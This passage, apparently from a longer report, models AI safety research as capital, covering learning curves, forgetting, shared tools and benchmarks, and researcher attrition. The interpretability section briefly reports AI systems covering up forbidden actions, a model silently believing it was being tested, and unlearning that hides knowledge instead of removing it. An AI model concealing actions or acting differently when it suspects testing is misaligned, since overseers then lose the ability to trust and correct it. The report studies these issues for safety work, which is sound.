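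If the whole field shares its experience, it can keep learning at a steady pace as long as it keeps growing. If it grows 21 percent a year, its total experience eventually grows at the same rate, which on an 80 percent learning curve raises output per hour by about 6 percent a year. This compounding comes entirely from the growing workforce, so the rate of improvement starts to fall when the workforce stops growing.

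Problems may also get harder as a field solves the easy ones. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth that research produces as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Each researcher was therefore contributing less than an eighteenth as much to the rate of growth, a decline of roughly 6 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines everywhere they looked.

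Chip researchers presumably gained experience throughout this period, so the eighteenfold increase already accounts for what they learned. It doesn't mean they got worse at their jobs, because the problems may have become harder faster than the researchers improved.

Research would also look more productive if Bloom and colleagues had counted absolute gains. Each doubling adds twice as many components to a chip as the one before, but their measure counts it as the same amount of growth. For AI safety, the right measure might be the number of separate problems solved, and nobody knows whether those are getting harder at a similar rate. The field is young enough that many easy problems may remain, and each new kind of AI system may bring more. If so, learning could raise the field's output for some years before increasing difficulty offsets the gains.

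### What a team forgets when it stops

A company can lose experience when its output falls, an effect economists call organizational forgetting. Wright's curve leaves this out because it counts every unit ever built, so a plant that closed for ten years would reopen exactly as efficient as it was. In 2000 the economist Lanier Benkard reported evidence of forgetting in Lockheed's production of airliners. A research team that pauses can likewise lose some skill, as well as the work it would have done in that time.

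Evidence from other factories is mixed. A detailed study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed. Lafond and colleagues say this result does not hold across their own data. Production of one Ford armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labor needed for each car kept falling. The Ford plant was still building cars, though, and a team that stops completely may forget more than one that slows down.

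Suppose a research team adds one year of experience for every year it works and forgets a fraction *f* of its total each year. Its experience *E* then changes at the rate

d*E*/d*t* = 1 − *fE*.

Experience would keep growing if the team forgot nothing, but with *f* = 0.3 it levels off at 1/*f*, or 3.3 years' worth. The team then has to keep working to stay at that level.

If the team stops for two years, it keeps 55 percent of its experience. On an 80 percent curve, its output per hour is then about 17 percent lower when it restarts. Output falls much less than experience because the curve is so flat for experienced people. Output per hour would halve only after the team had forgotten 88 percent of what it knew, which would take about seven years. These figures assume that the same people return, and the loss would be larger if some had left.

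Experience can also lose value when the work changes. Benkard found that only part of what Lockheed learned on one version of its airliner carried over to the next. In memory chips, economists found that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of the seven cases they studied. So a team that switches to new work faces something like the pivot penalty individual researchers face when they change topics.

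This weakens the simplest growth model's plan for a deadline 20 years away, in which everyone recruits and trains for 15 years and then does research for five. Teachers who have done no research for 15 years will have forgotten much of what they are supposed to teach, and the whole field will begin its five years of research near the bottom of the learning curve. If a few teams do research throughout, newcomers can learn from people who are still in practice.

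## Tools, code and datasets as durable research capital

Much of what a research team learns stays in its members' heads, and the team loses it when they leave. If one of them writes a program that does part of the work, her colleagues and people at other organizations can keep using it after she has gone. Many people can use the program at once, and it can help the thousandth user as much as the first, whereas a mentor can teach only one or two people at a time.

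Software, datasets and collections of research materials come closer to stored labor than anything else a planner can make. But she can't redirect the hours that went into a program to other work, just as she can't with a finished proof. The program only spares other people the hours they would have spent doing what it does, and only while they still need it done.

### What a shared tool is worth

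If *U* people use a tool, each of them saves *s* hours a year, and upkeep takes *M* hours a year, then over a useful life of *T* years the tool returns

(*U* × *s* − *M*) × *T*

hours. Suppose programmers spend 5,000 hours building a software library that 200 researchers use. Each researcher saves 20 hours a year, and upkeep takes 1,000 hours a year, so the net saving is 3,000 hours a year. If the library lasts two years, it returns 6,000 hours, or 1.2 for each hour of building. If it lasts six years, it returns 18,000, or 3.6 for each hour.

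Savings that come after the deadline don't count. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the planner should replace *T* in the formula with the expected number of useful years, (1 − *e*^(−*hT*))/*h*.

| Hazard rate | Return per hour, two-year life | Return per hour, six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.045 (Ord) | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| 0.13 (Greenblatt) | 1.06 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 (Lifland and colleagues) | 0.83 | 1.4 |

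Attrition doesn't appear here, because when a researcher leaves, her replacement can use the same library. But the table assumes the library is ready immediately. If it takes a year to build, the last figure falls from 1.4 to 0.9, and the programmers should have done research instead.

Maintaining a tool can be a better use of time than building one. Suppose the library would stop working after two years without maintenance, because the software around it changes, but would last six years with it. Without maintenance, the 5,000 hours spent building it save 8,000, or 1.6 hours for each hour spent. Maintaining it for six years takes another 6,000 hours and saves 16,000 more over the four extra years of use, or about 2.7 hours for each hour of maintenance.

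The counterfactual share matters as much for tools as for recruits. If another group would have released an equally good library a year later, the first group spent 5,000 hours and can take credit for only one year's net saving of 3,000 hours.

### What biologists gain from shared materials

Biologists share cells, microbes and DNA as well as data. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, measured how much this sharing helps later research by studying biological resource centers, which store living materials, verify their identity and send them to other scientists. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC).

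Important discoveries are more likely to end up in a major collection, so their papers would attract more citations anyway. To account for this, Furman and Stern studied materials that ATCC took over from smaller collections for reasons unrelated to how much scientists used them. *How research goes viral* (Dizikes, 2012) reports that they compared 108 papers that had first described such materials with 108 similar papers. The papers linked to ATCC were already more important, with about twice as many citations a year as the others. After the transfer, their citations rose by a further 57 to 135 percent, depending on the method of calculation.

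Furman and Stern found that the benefit also grew with time, from an increase of about 40 percent in the first years after a transfer to over 125 percent after ten years. Scientists use most research for only a few years after publication, so the collection seems to have slowed these papers' depreciation. Some of the growth might have happened anyway if the papers were naturally longer-lived, and the data could not fully separate the two explanations.

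Citations to the same authors' closely related papers also rose, when they should have fallen if scientists had just switched to ATCC's materials from similar ones. The extra citations to the ATCC-linked work came from papers that covered several subjects, while papers on a single subject cited it slightly less than before.

Part of the benefit is that a center can check materials once for everyone. In the 1970s, biologists discovered that HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other widely used cell lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. A scientist who gets cells from a colleague may have to spend weeks confirming what they are. A center can buy better equipment for this and spread the cost over everyone who orders the cells.

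Collections also preserve things before anyone knows what they are for. *Thermus aquaticus*, a microbe that lives in hot springs, had no practical use when ATCC first received it. More than 15 years after its discovery, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way to copy DNA, and won a Nobel Prize.

In an earlier talk, *A Penny for your Quotes?* (2007), Furman and Stern estimated that a deposit costs about $10,000 and produces 8 to 37 extra citations in five years, or one for every $270 to $1,240. University biology departments spent $2,400 to $4,200 per citation. Furman and Stern concluded that preserving and checking existing materials returned three to ten times as much as paying for another experiment. Citations are only a rough measure of usefulness, and experiments must first produce the materials to preserve. But a gap this large suggests that biology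 was spending too little on its collections.

Living stock collections have trouble finding steady support. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* explains that they are especially hard to sustain over the long term because their contents have to be kept growing and reproducing. Furman and Stern noted that owners often abandon even well-run collections.

### The Protein Data Bank

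The Protein Data Bank is a free archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and had nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to *Protein Data Bank*, a review of its contents and users.

In 2014, when the Protein Data Bank had about 90,000 structures, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimated that determining them all again might cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. But replacement cost measures what went into the archive, and biologists probably wouldn't redo every structure if they lost it.

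*The economic impact of open science*, a review of the evidence on sharing research, cites an estimate that the data bank saves researchers time worth $2.5 billion a year, a measure closer to the formula for a tool's value. At $100 an hour, that is 25 million hours a year, or about 14,000 people working full time.

This rough estimate combines website traffic with figures from a study of another resource, the European Bioinformatics Institute. Users of the institute's data reported savings worth £2.6 billion to £11 billion a year, but the study put their willingness to pay at only £1.25 billion. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* gives a larger estimate for the data bank, $5.5 billion a year. It multiplies the time people spend using the site and its data by their pay, assuming the data is worth at least that much to them. This method would therefore assign the site a higher value if it became slower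 and people kept using it.

Old entries can also improve, because scientists deposit their experimental measurements along with the structures they infer from them, and others can reinterpret the measurements when better software comes along. Nobody in 1971 could have planned for AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that learned from the archive to predict protein structures.

### Losing people and losing buildings

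The durability of tools may not justify putting them ahead of people. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the Nazi dismissals of scientists and the bombing of German universities in World War II to compare the effects of losing each. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

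*War and Science in Ukraine* reports a similar pattern since Russia's invasion. The war has damaged buildings or equipment at 22 percent of the country's top universities, but the loss of scientists explains most of the fall in research.

These studies show that money can replace physical equipment more easily than people. They don't show that buildings are a bad investment. The German universities recovered because somebody paid to rebuild them, and 10 percent of a department's buildings may cost much less than 10 percent of its scientists over their careers. If the deadline is near, though, a field might not have time to rebuild even its physical equipment.

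Code falls somewhere in between. A fire can't destroy a software library that thousands of people have copied, but if everyone who understands the code leaves, the copies gradually stop working. So tools depend on keeping at least a few of the people who know them well.

### Shared tools in AI safety

Inspect is a free framework for testing AI models that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024. A researcher supplies the tasks and a way of scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the model and records the results. Before Inspect, each group had to write much of the same code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had built its own system, Vivaria, and later began moving to Inspect. METR gave up some of its work on Vivaria by moving, but it could then share the upkeep with others.

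Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 as a tool for researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models. It lets them read and change a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it processes text. It originally converted each model to a common format, so that an experiment written for one could run on another. This saves users a lot of work, but someone has to write a new conversion whenever a company releases a model with a different design.

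Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin built, lets people explore the inside of a model without installing anything. Its maintainers have to pay for servers and look after the code. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey released a new interpretability method in *Circuits Updates* with an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia, so they didn't have to build their own site.

It is hard to say how many hours such tools save, because a download might be a researcher, a whole class, or an automatic test that reinstalls the software every night. The maintainers of the 5,000-hour library would learn more by asking a sample of users what they would do without it. To break even before any deadline, the library needs 175 users if it lasts two years and 92 if it lasts six.

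### How quickly research capital loses value

Economists have long assumed that the results of companies' research and development lose about 15 percent of their value a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, assumes annual losses of 10 percent for drug companies, 22 percent for software publishers and 40 percent for computer makers.

The table applies these rates to the library, assuming no deadline. Together, its users save 4,000 hours in the first year, but the savings shrink as the library becomes outdated, while upkeep stays at 1,000 hours a year. The maintainers stop when upkeep takes more time than the library saves.

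| Yearly loss of value | Years before maintainers stop | Return per hour of building |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (Cook and Corlouer's assumption for safety research) | 46 | 10.6 |
| 10 percent (drug companies) | 13 | 3.1 |
| 15 percent (common assumption) | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 22 percent (software publishers) | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 40 percent (computer makers) | 2.7 | 0.6 |

At 22 percent, adding Ord's hazard rate lowers the return from 1.3 to 1.2, and adding a rate of 0.13 lowers it to 1.06. The choice between the 10 percent and 40 percent rates matters much more, so a planner who has forecast the deadline should also spend time estimating how long the tool will stay useful.

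The rates for companies measure how quickly research stops earning profits for its owner, not how quickly it stops being useful. When a drug's patent expires, rivals can copy it and the owner's profits collapse, but the drug works as well as before. People trying to reduce an existential risk want others to copy their results, so their research may stay useful longer than the company rates suggest, except where the technology itself changes, as it does in computing. AI safety tools depend on computing technology, so 3 percent looks very low for them.

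### Benchmarks that models outgrow

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. It is useful only while models fail some of the tasks, so it loses value as they improve. GLUE, a collection of language tests, appeared in 2018. By 2019, researchers had built a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, and by early 2021 models had passed the human score on that too.

A benchmark can no longer show which leading model is best once they all score about 97 percent. Many of the remaining failures may be mistakes in the answer key. Models can also score this high without becoming more capable if the questions were in their training data.

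Making a benchmark harder extends its useful life less than one might expect. Suppose the best model today scores 20 percent, which means its odds of getting a question right are 1 to 4, and the benchmark stops being useful at 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. The odds have to double about 6.2 times to get there, which takes 25 months if they double every four months. A much harder version, on which the best model scores only 5 percent, would last 34 months. The builders may have spent much more time to gain those nine months, and if AI progress doubled in speed, both versions would last half as long.

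The figures are illustrative, and real scores rise in jumps. But the figures give builders a reason to keep the longer-lasting parts, such as the grading software and the methods for writing questions, separate from the questions. Builders can then replace the questions without starting again.

A benchmark can also be useful beyond its original purpose. WMDP, released in 2024, tests whether a model has knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers have used its cybersecurity questions to develop "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove such knowledge, and have published some of the resulting models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined these models and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. WMDP stays useful for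 this work even as models' scores rise, because the researchers want to know whether a low score after unlearning means the knowledge is gone.

### What Anthropic's interpretability team could keep

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, the team announced that it was now concentrating on work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

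Researchers had found it difficult to explain a model completely, and the need for practical help had grown. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read what a model writes may miss problems. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift toward practical work that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier.

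A team that wants results within 18 months makes the same kind of choice as a planner who assumes a high hazard rate, although Lindsey's reasons concern present needs rather than a forecast. Once a plan has changed, one can also see which earlier investments still help.

Methods for translating activations into text have worked well. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured much of the information in the activations. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses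 tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on its deployed models, though the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defense.

Some parts of these tools stay useful longer than others. Each trained pair starts as two copies of the model under study, so a new model needs a new pair. The training code and the idea carry over, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the code along with trained pairs for several open models.

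Software built around a research tool can stay useful after the tool becomes obsolete. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's new method is a better version that leaves out the noisiest of the data used in the original. The original lens lost much of its value within a year, but researchers can keep using the programs they built for it because the new lens has the same mathematical form.

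Sparse autoencoders are a harder case. Single neurons in a model often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson still called these autoencoders a valuable tool.

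Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the confusing neurons in one much-studied image model came mostly from ordinary design problems. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer. With a better design, but the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99 to 100 percent of them. If the same is true of language models, researchers can study neurons directly, and they spent many of their hours on autoencoders solving a problem that was smaller than it looked.

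Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that short descriptions of a language model's neurons could predict when those neurons would become active. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) admired the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' private models. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behavior, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

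The dispute over sparse autoencoders is too unsettled to write them off, but a planner can already identify tools whose value depends less on its outcome. A library for reading a model's activations is useful to both sides, since researchers need the activations whether they study neurons or train autoencoders.

### General and specialized tools

A general tool has more possible users and is more likely to survive a change of plan, but a specialized one usually saves each user more time. If the specialized tool lasts two years and the general one six, the specialized tool has to save 2.7 times as many hours a year, after upkeep, to be worth as much at Ord's hazard rate. At a rate of 0.4, it has to save only 1.7 times as many, because the general tool is unlikely to get its full six years of use. A monitor built for this year's models can therefore be a sensible investment for someone who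 expects a short wait, even if it will be useless for next year's models.

General tools are risky because their builders have to guess what many different people will need, and a framework that tries to suit everyone may end up with no users. It is often safer to solve one team's problem first and generalize the solution once other teams ask for it. This approach will make even more sense if AI keeps lowering the cost of writing software.

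A collection can also be general-purpose even though each item in it is specialized. Very few people were interested in *Thermus aquaticus* when ATCC took it in. ATCC could keep it along with all the other microbes, so it did not have to guess which would matter most.

AI safety researchers can preserve trained models, data and code from finished projects. Suppose it takes 20 hours to document a project's materials and store them safely, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that they will later save somebody 2,000 hours. The expected saving is 40 hours, twice the time spent. But the researcher who spends the 20 hours probably won't be the one who benefits. Furman and Stern point out that scientists have little reason to help others check their work, and may even prefer to avoid the scrutiny. A funder who wants these materials to survive will probably have to pay someone to look after them.

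## Attrition, burnout and short careers as depreciation

Recruiting and training researchers is only as valuable as the work they go on to do, and many people leave a field within a few years. This attrition shrinks a field's workforce in the same way that depreciation reduces a machine's value. If people leave at a constant rate *d*, the share remaining after *t* years is *e*^(−*dt*), and half have left after ln 2/*d* years.

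| Yearly loss | Half-life | Left after ten years | Labor needed to replace leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 13.9 years | 61 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 6.9 years | 37 percent | 50 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.5 years | 14 percent | 100 percent |

The last column assumes that the workforce would grow 20 percent a year if everybody worked only on recruiting and training and nobody left. A field that loses 20 percent of its workers a year would then have to stop all research to keep its size.

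### What better retention is worth

A researcher's expected useful time is still 1/(*h* + *d*) years. The table shows what happens if the field reduces its annual losses from 10 percent to 5 percent.

| Hazard rate | Useful years at 10 percent | Useful years at 5 percent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 71 percent |
| 0.045 (Ord) | 6.9 | 10.5 | 53 percent |
| 0.13 (Greenblatt) | 4.3 | 5.6 | 28 percent |
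| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 20 percent |
| 0.4 (Lifland and colleagues) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 11 percent |

Retention is most valuable when the deadline is far away. If the deadline is near, it will probably end a researcher's useful work before she would have resigned.

Better retention usually costs something, such as shorter hours or time spent supporting colleagues. If a measure takes up a share *x* of everyone's working time and lowers the yearly loss by Δ, it increases total research when

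*x* < Δ/(*h* + *d*).

Cutting losses from 10 to 5 percent would be worth up to 34 percent of everyone's time at Ord's rate, and up to 10 percent at a hazard rate of 0.4.

Keeping an experienced researcher also compares well with training a new one. Under the middle assumptions about MATS, a fellow returns about 750 mentor hours at Ord's rate. An experienced researcher who works 1,600 hours a year and decides to stay supplies about 11,000, as much as about 15 fellows. At a rate of 0.4, the figure rises to about 21 fellows, because a fellow, unlike an experienced researcher, needs a year before contributing. A short deadline therefore lowers the total value of retention but raises its value relative to training.

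Nobody knows who is about to resign, though, so a program has to cover many people who would have stayed anyway. If it halves a 10 percent annual loss, it keeps one extra person a year for every 20 it covers. At Ord's rate, and at $40,800 per fellow, the program beats the fellowship if it costs less than about $30,000 a year per person covered.

### How long scientists stay in their fields

In *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018) studied how long 71,164 scientists in astronomy, 20,704 in ecology and 17,646 in robotics went on publishing (Georgia Tech, *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*). They counted a scientist as entering a field when she first published in its principal journal (The Scientist, *Scientists Don’t Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*). The time it took for half of a cohort to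 leave fell from 35 years in the 1960s to five by the 2010s.

Many of these people may have had little choice. Universities now award many more doctorates without a matching increase in academic posts. The share of scientists who never lead a paper rose from 25 to 60 percent, and these supporting scientists often move between temporary jobs. Where short contracts are the cause, a funder can reduce attrition by offering longer ones.

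Sidelmann and Grimstrup (2025), in *Competition and survival in modern academia*, criticize the earlier study for relying on a list of principal journals, which may miss some of a scientist's papers as the number of journals grows. They instead collected the complete publication records of 30,149 theoretical physicists. Nearly all of those who started before the 1980s were still publishing more than a decade later, compared with half or fewer by the 2010s.

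The largest study, *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024), followed 142,776 scientists who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010. It covers 16 disciplines in 38 countries.

| Scientists and when they started | Time until half had left | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, ecology and robotics, 1960s | 35 years | 2 percent |
| Astronomy, ecology and robotics, 2010s | 5 years | 14 percent |
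| 16 disciplines, 2000 | about 11 years | 6 percent |
| 16 disciplines, 2010 | 7 to 8 years | 9 percent |
| Theoretical physics, 2010s | 10 years or less | 7 percent or more |

The studies find changes of different sizes, but all in the same direction. An attrition rate of 10 percent is a reasonable guess for a modern science, if people who stop publishing have also stopped doing useful research.

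### Why a constant rate misleads

Newcomers usually leave more often than veterans. Among the scientists who started in 2000, 8 percent of those still publishing left in the third year, 5 percent in the tenth and 4.5 percent in the twelfth. The rate then rose to about 7 percent in the nineteenth. Some of that rise may not be real, because a scientist who is between papers when the data end looks like one who has quit.

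The pattern is weaker in the 2010 cohort. Kwiek and Szymula describe its risk as rising until the sixth year and then falling, but the counts in their table imply a rate of 9 to 11 percent in every year from the second to the ninth. A constant rate fits this cohort fairly well.

Even where the attrition rate falls, experience may not be what keeps people in the field. Suppose half of all newcomers leave at a rate of 20 percent a year and the other half at 2 percent. The group at first loses 11 percent a year. After ten years it loses less than 5 percent a year because most of the people in the first half have left, although no individual has become more likely to stay.

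At a hazard rate of 0.02, the average newcomer in this example does 14.8 years of useful work, but a planner who assumed the initial 11 percent would last forever would expect only 7.7. At a hazard rate of 0.4, the figures are 2.02 and 1.96, so the mistake hardly matters.

The opposite mistake is to apply the veterans' attrition rate to everybody. If a field grows 21 percent a year while 10 percent of its people leave, 58 percent of its members joined within the last three years, so the veterans' rate will understate its losses.

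Early departures are more common, but each is usually a smaller loss, because a team can replace a beginner much more quickly than a senior researcher.

### Five kinds of loss

In AGU's *Scientists who leave academia aren't dropouts. They're scientists* (2018), a former researcher who had moved into policy and then science communication objected to the 2018 study. The objection matters for AI safety because much of the research takes place in companies. Someone who leaves a university for a company's safety team may publish less but do more to reduce the risk.

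The next table starts with a researcher who would otherwise do 6.9 more years of useful work, the expected figure given Ord's hazard rate and 10 percent attrition. The sizes of the changes are only examples.

| What happens | Useful years lost |
|---|---|
| She leaves the field | 6.9 |
| She changes employer and loses three months | 0.25 |
| She loses commitment and halves her hours | 3.4 |
| She stays, but her skills lose 5 percent of their value a year | 1.8 |
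| She moves to work that makes AI more capable | 6.9, plus any effect on the deadline |

The table understates the loss from a researcher's change of employer if her old team forgets part of what she knew, and overstates it if she does better work in the new job, which is often why people move.

If a researcher moves to capabilities work and brings the deadline closer, the field can lose much more than her own research, as it can with recruits who speed up AI. She might also make the companies' systems safer from within, so the overall effect depends on the job.

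Outdated skills are easy to overlook because they don't change the headcount. The rule for retention applies to them too. If keeping up with new methods prevents a 5 percent yearly loss of skill, it is worth up to 26 percent of a researcher's time at Ord's rate, and up to 9 percent at a rate of 0.4.

### Retention in effective altruism

In *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), Ben Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours collected estimates of how many people drop out of effective altruism. He counted people as dropouts if they had stopped taking part in the community and had also stopped working in ways its members consider especially useful. The first two rows of the table instead use the measure from *Empirical data on value drift*, which counts anyone who gave less money or equivalent effort than before.

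| Group | Period | Lost | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people giving the equivalent of half their income | 5 years | 44 percent | 12 percent |
| 22 people giving the equivalent of a tenth | 5 years | 64 percent | 20 percent |
| About 1,500 people who took a 2014 survey | 4 years | 40 percent | 13 percent |
| 17 early staff and volunteers at one organization | 9 years | 18 percent | 2 percent |
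| 69 people at a 2014 retreat | 6 years | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| 24 speakers at that retreat | 6 years | 4 percent | 1 percent |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each row counts. Seven of the 16 largest givers reduced their commitment, but only about two left altogether. The groups also differ in how involved people were at the start. Todd thought having friends or colleagues in the movement was probably the most important reason people stayed.

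Todd also looked at about 27 people who had made the career changes 80,000 Hours valued most, and found none had dropped out after an average of two years. That is encouraging, but a group this small could have no dropouts even if the true rate were 5 percent a year.

Todd guessed that 20 percent of the 2,000 or so most engaged members would leave or become less involved over five years, or about 4.5 percent a year. He guessed 10 percent for the 500 most committed and socially integrated. At Ord's hazard rate, a yearly loss of 4.5 percent gives about 11 useful years, compared with 6.9 for a yearly loss of 10 percent.

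Each of these samples leaves some people out. The two groups of givers were people whom one member of the movement happened to know. Todd's team relied first on its own knowledge to decide who from the retreat was still involved. The survey estimate compares the 1,500 people who answered in 2014 with the 885 who said in 2018 that they had joined by 2014, but it doesn't track individuals. It would therefore count active members who no longer answered surveys as lost, and early members who answered only the later survey as kept.

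Most members were also under 35, so the samples give little evidence about what happens when people have children or reach middle age. Todd also set aside the chance that the whole movement might collapse. He noted that it had not yet been through a major scandal, but FTX went bankrupt two years later. A planner should add this risk separately. A 2 percent yearly chance of a crisis that drives out half the members would add one percentage point to the expected yearly loss.

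### Retention in AI safety

The best attrition figures for AI safety come from training programs. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, utilistrutil reported that only one of the 72 respondents was working on AI capabilities. Two more alumni working on capabilities replied months later. Including them would give three out of 74, or 4 percent, but utilistrutil considers that figure misleading because it leaves out other late replies. More than 80 alumni had not replied when the survey closed, and any who had moved to capabilities work might have been especially reluctant to say so.

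Most replies to MATS's 2025 survey came from fellows in its sixth, seventh and eighth programs. These fellows had little time to leave the field before answering, so even if every fellow had replied, the survey would not show how many will still be in the field after five years.

A loss of about 7 percent a year would leave the 80 percent that MATS reports if all its older alumni had entered the field and spent an average of three years in it. The true loss rate is lower if some never entered, and higher if most of those MATS could not trace have left. Todd proposed to remedy this by choosing a group in advance and tracking down every member five years later.

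News reports cover a different group, the safety staff of the leading companies. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems. Leike resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic that month to do similar research, so the field lost very little of his time.

In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, who had replaced Lilian Weng in 2024, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the company put its safety teams under a vice president for both research and safety, the second such merger in less than two years. A merger like this can move people away from safety work without anyone resigning, and a count of departures would not show it. Several former OpenAI employees had already gone to Anthropic by then, according to Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership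 turnover continues ahead of IPO*.

Some people leave in protest. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a week in February when safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the danger of human extinction, and that public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days. Such a resignation might bring in more people than it removes.

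We cannot estimate an attrition rate from these reports, because journalists write about senior people and public protests. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four companies. At an ordinary loss of 10 percent a year, about three would leave each month. A week with several resignations may therefore be normal turnover, unless the people leaving are unusually hard to replace or all have the same complaint.

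### Overwork as borrowing

Researchers cannot save hours for later, but they can work more now at the expense of later work. Someone who works late tonight gets more done today and may get less done tomorrow. If she keeps doing this for too long, she may leave the field and lose the years of work she would have done there.

Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, measured the first part of this exchange using records from British munitions factories in the First World War. The main data cover 122 weeks of observations in total across four groups of workers, two of women, one of men and one of teenage boys. Their hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. The factories paid most workers by the piece and so kept good records of output.

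Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced about as much as people who worked 56.

For the same total hours, working on Sunday instead of resting lowered a week's output by about 10 percent. Pencavel estimated that 48 hours of work over six days produced slightly more output than 70 hours over seven days. The government committee that had collected the data thought Sunday work raised output only in "quite short and isolated periods."

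Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, argues that a long week also harms people's work the following week, because it tires them more and leaves them less time to recover.

Making shells is very different from research, and Pencavel acknowledges that the data are few and come from a national emergency. They probably understate the harm of long hours, because workers who fell ill were absent from the records. But in a modern study of a call center, 1 percent more hours in a day went with about 0.9 percent more calls, with no threshold, compared with 0.17 percent more output for munitions workers above 49 hours a week, according to soon.works' summary *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*. Neither study assigned hours at random.

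The two figures lead to very different advice. A researcher who goes from 49 to 60 hours a week gets 20 percent more done by the call center figure, but only 3.5 percent more by the munitions figure. At Ord's hazard rate, working the longer week indefinitely reduces her total expected work if it raises her yearly chance of leaving by more than 2.9 percentage points using the call center figure, or 0.5 points using the munitions figure.

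That chance is hard to measure by surveying working researchers. *Early career researchers and mental health* studied 134 people, of whom 92 were doctoral students and 42 had research contracts. Anyone who had already burned out and quit would be missing from such a sample, just as the sick were missing from the munitions records.

MATS alumni mention causes of strain other than long hours. One found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that the people they met through MATS had helped enormously. Since 29 percent of those surveyed were working independently, isolation could affect a large part of the field. At Ord's rate, a researcher who spends 5 percent of her time talking to colleagues in a shared office would make up for that time if her chance of leaving each year fell by 0.7 percentage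 points.

### When a final sprint is rational

If the deadline is near, the later labor that a researcher gives up by overworking might never have been useful. If a team knows that a company will hand its AI research over to AI systems in three months, and that nothing can reduce the risk after that, the team has no reason to save its strength for the fourth month. Nearsightedness may also make hours just before the deadline worth more than earlier ones.

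Usually the team doesn't know the date. Suppose a researcher works 60 hours a week instead of 49 for six months, which adds some chance that she burns out at the end and leaves the field for good. The table shows the largest added chance at which the sprint still increases her total expected research, assuming ordinary attrition of 10 percent a year afterwards.

| Hazard rate | Call center figure (20 percent more output) | Munitions figure (3.5 percent more output) |
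|---|---|---|
| 0.045 (Ord) | 1.5 percent | 0.3 percent |
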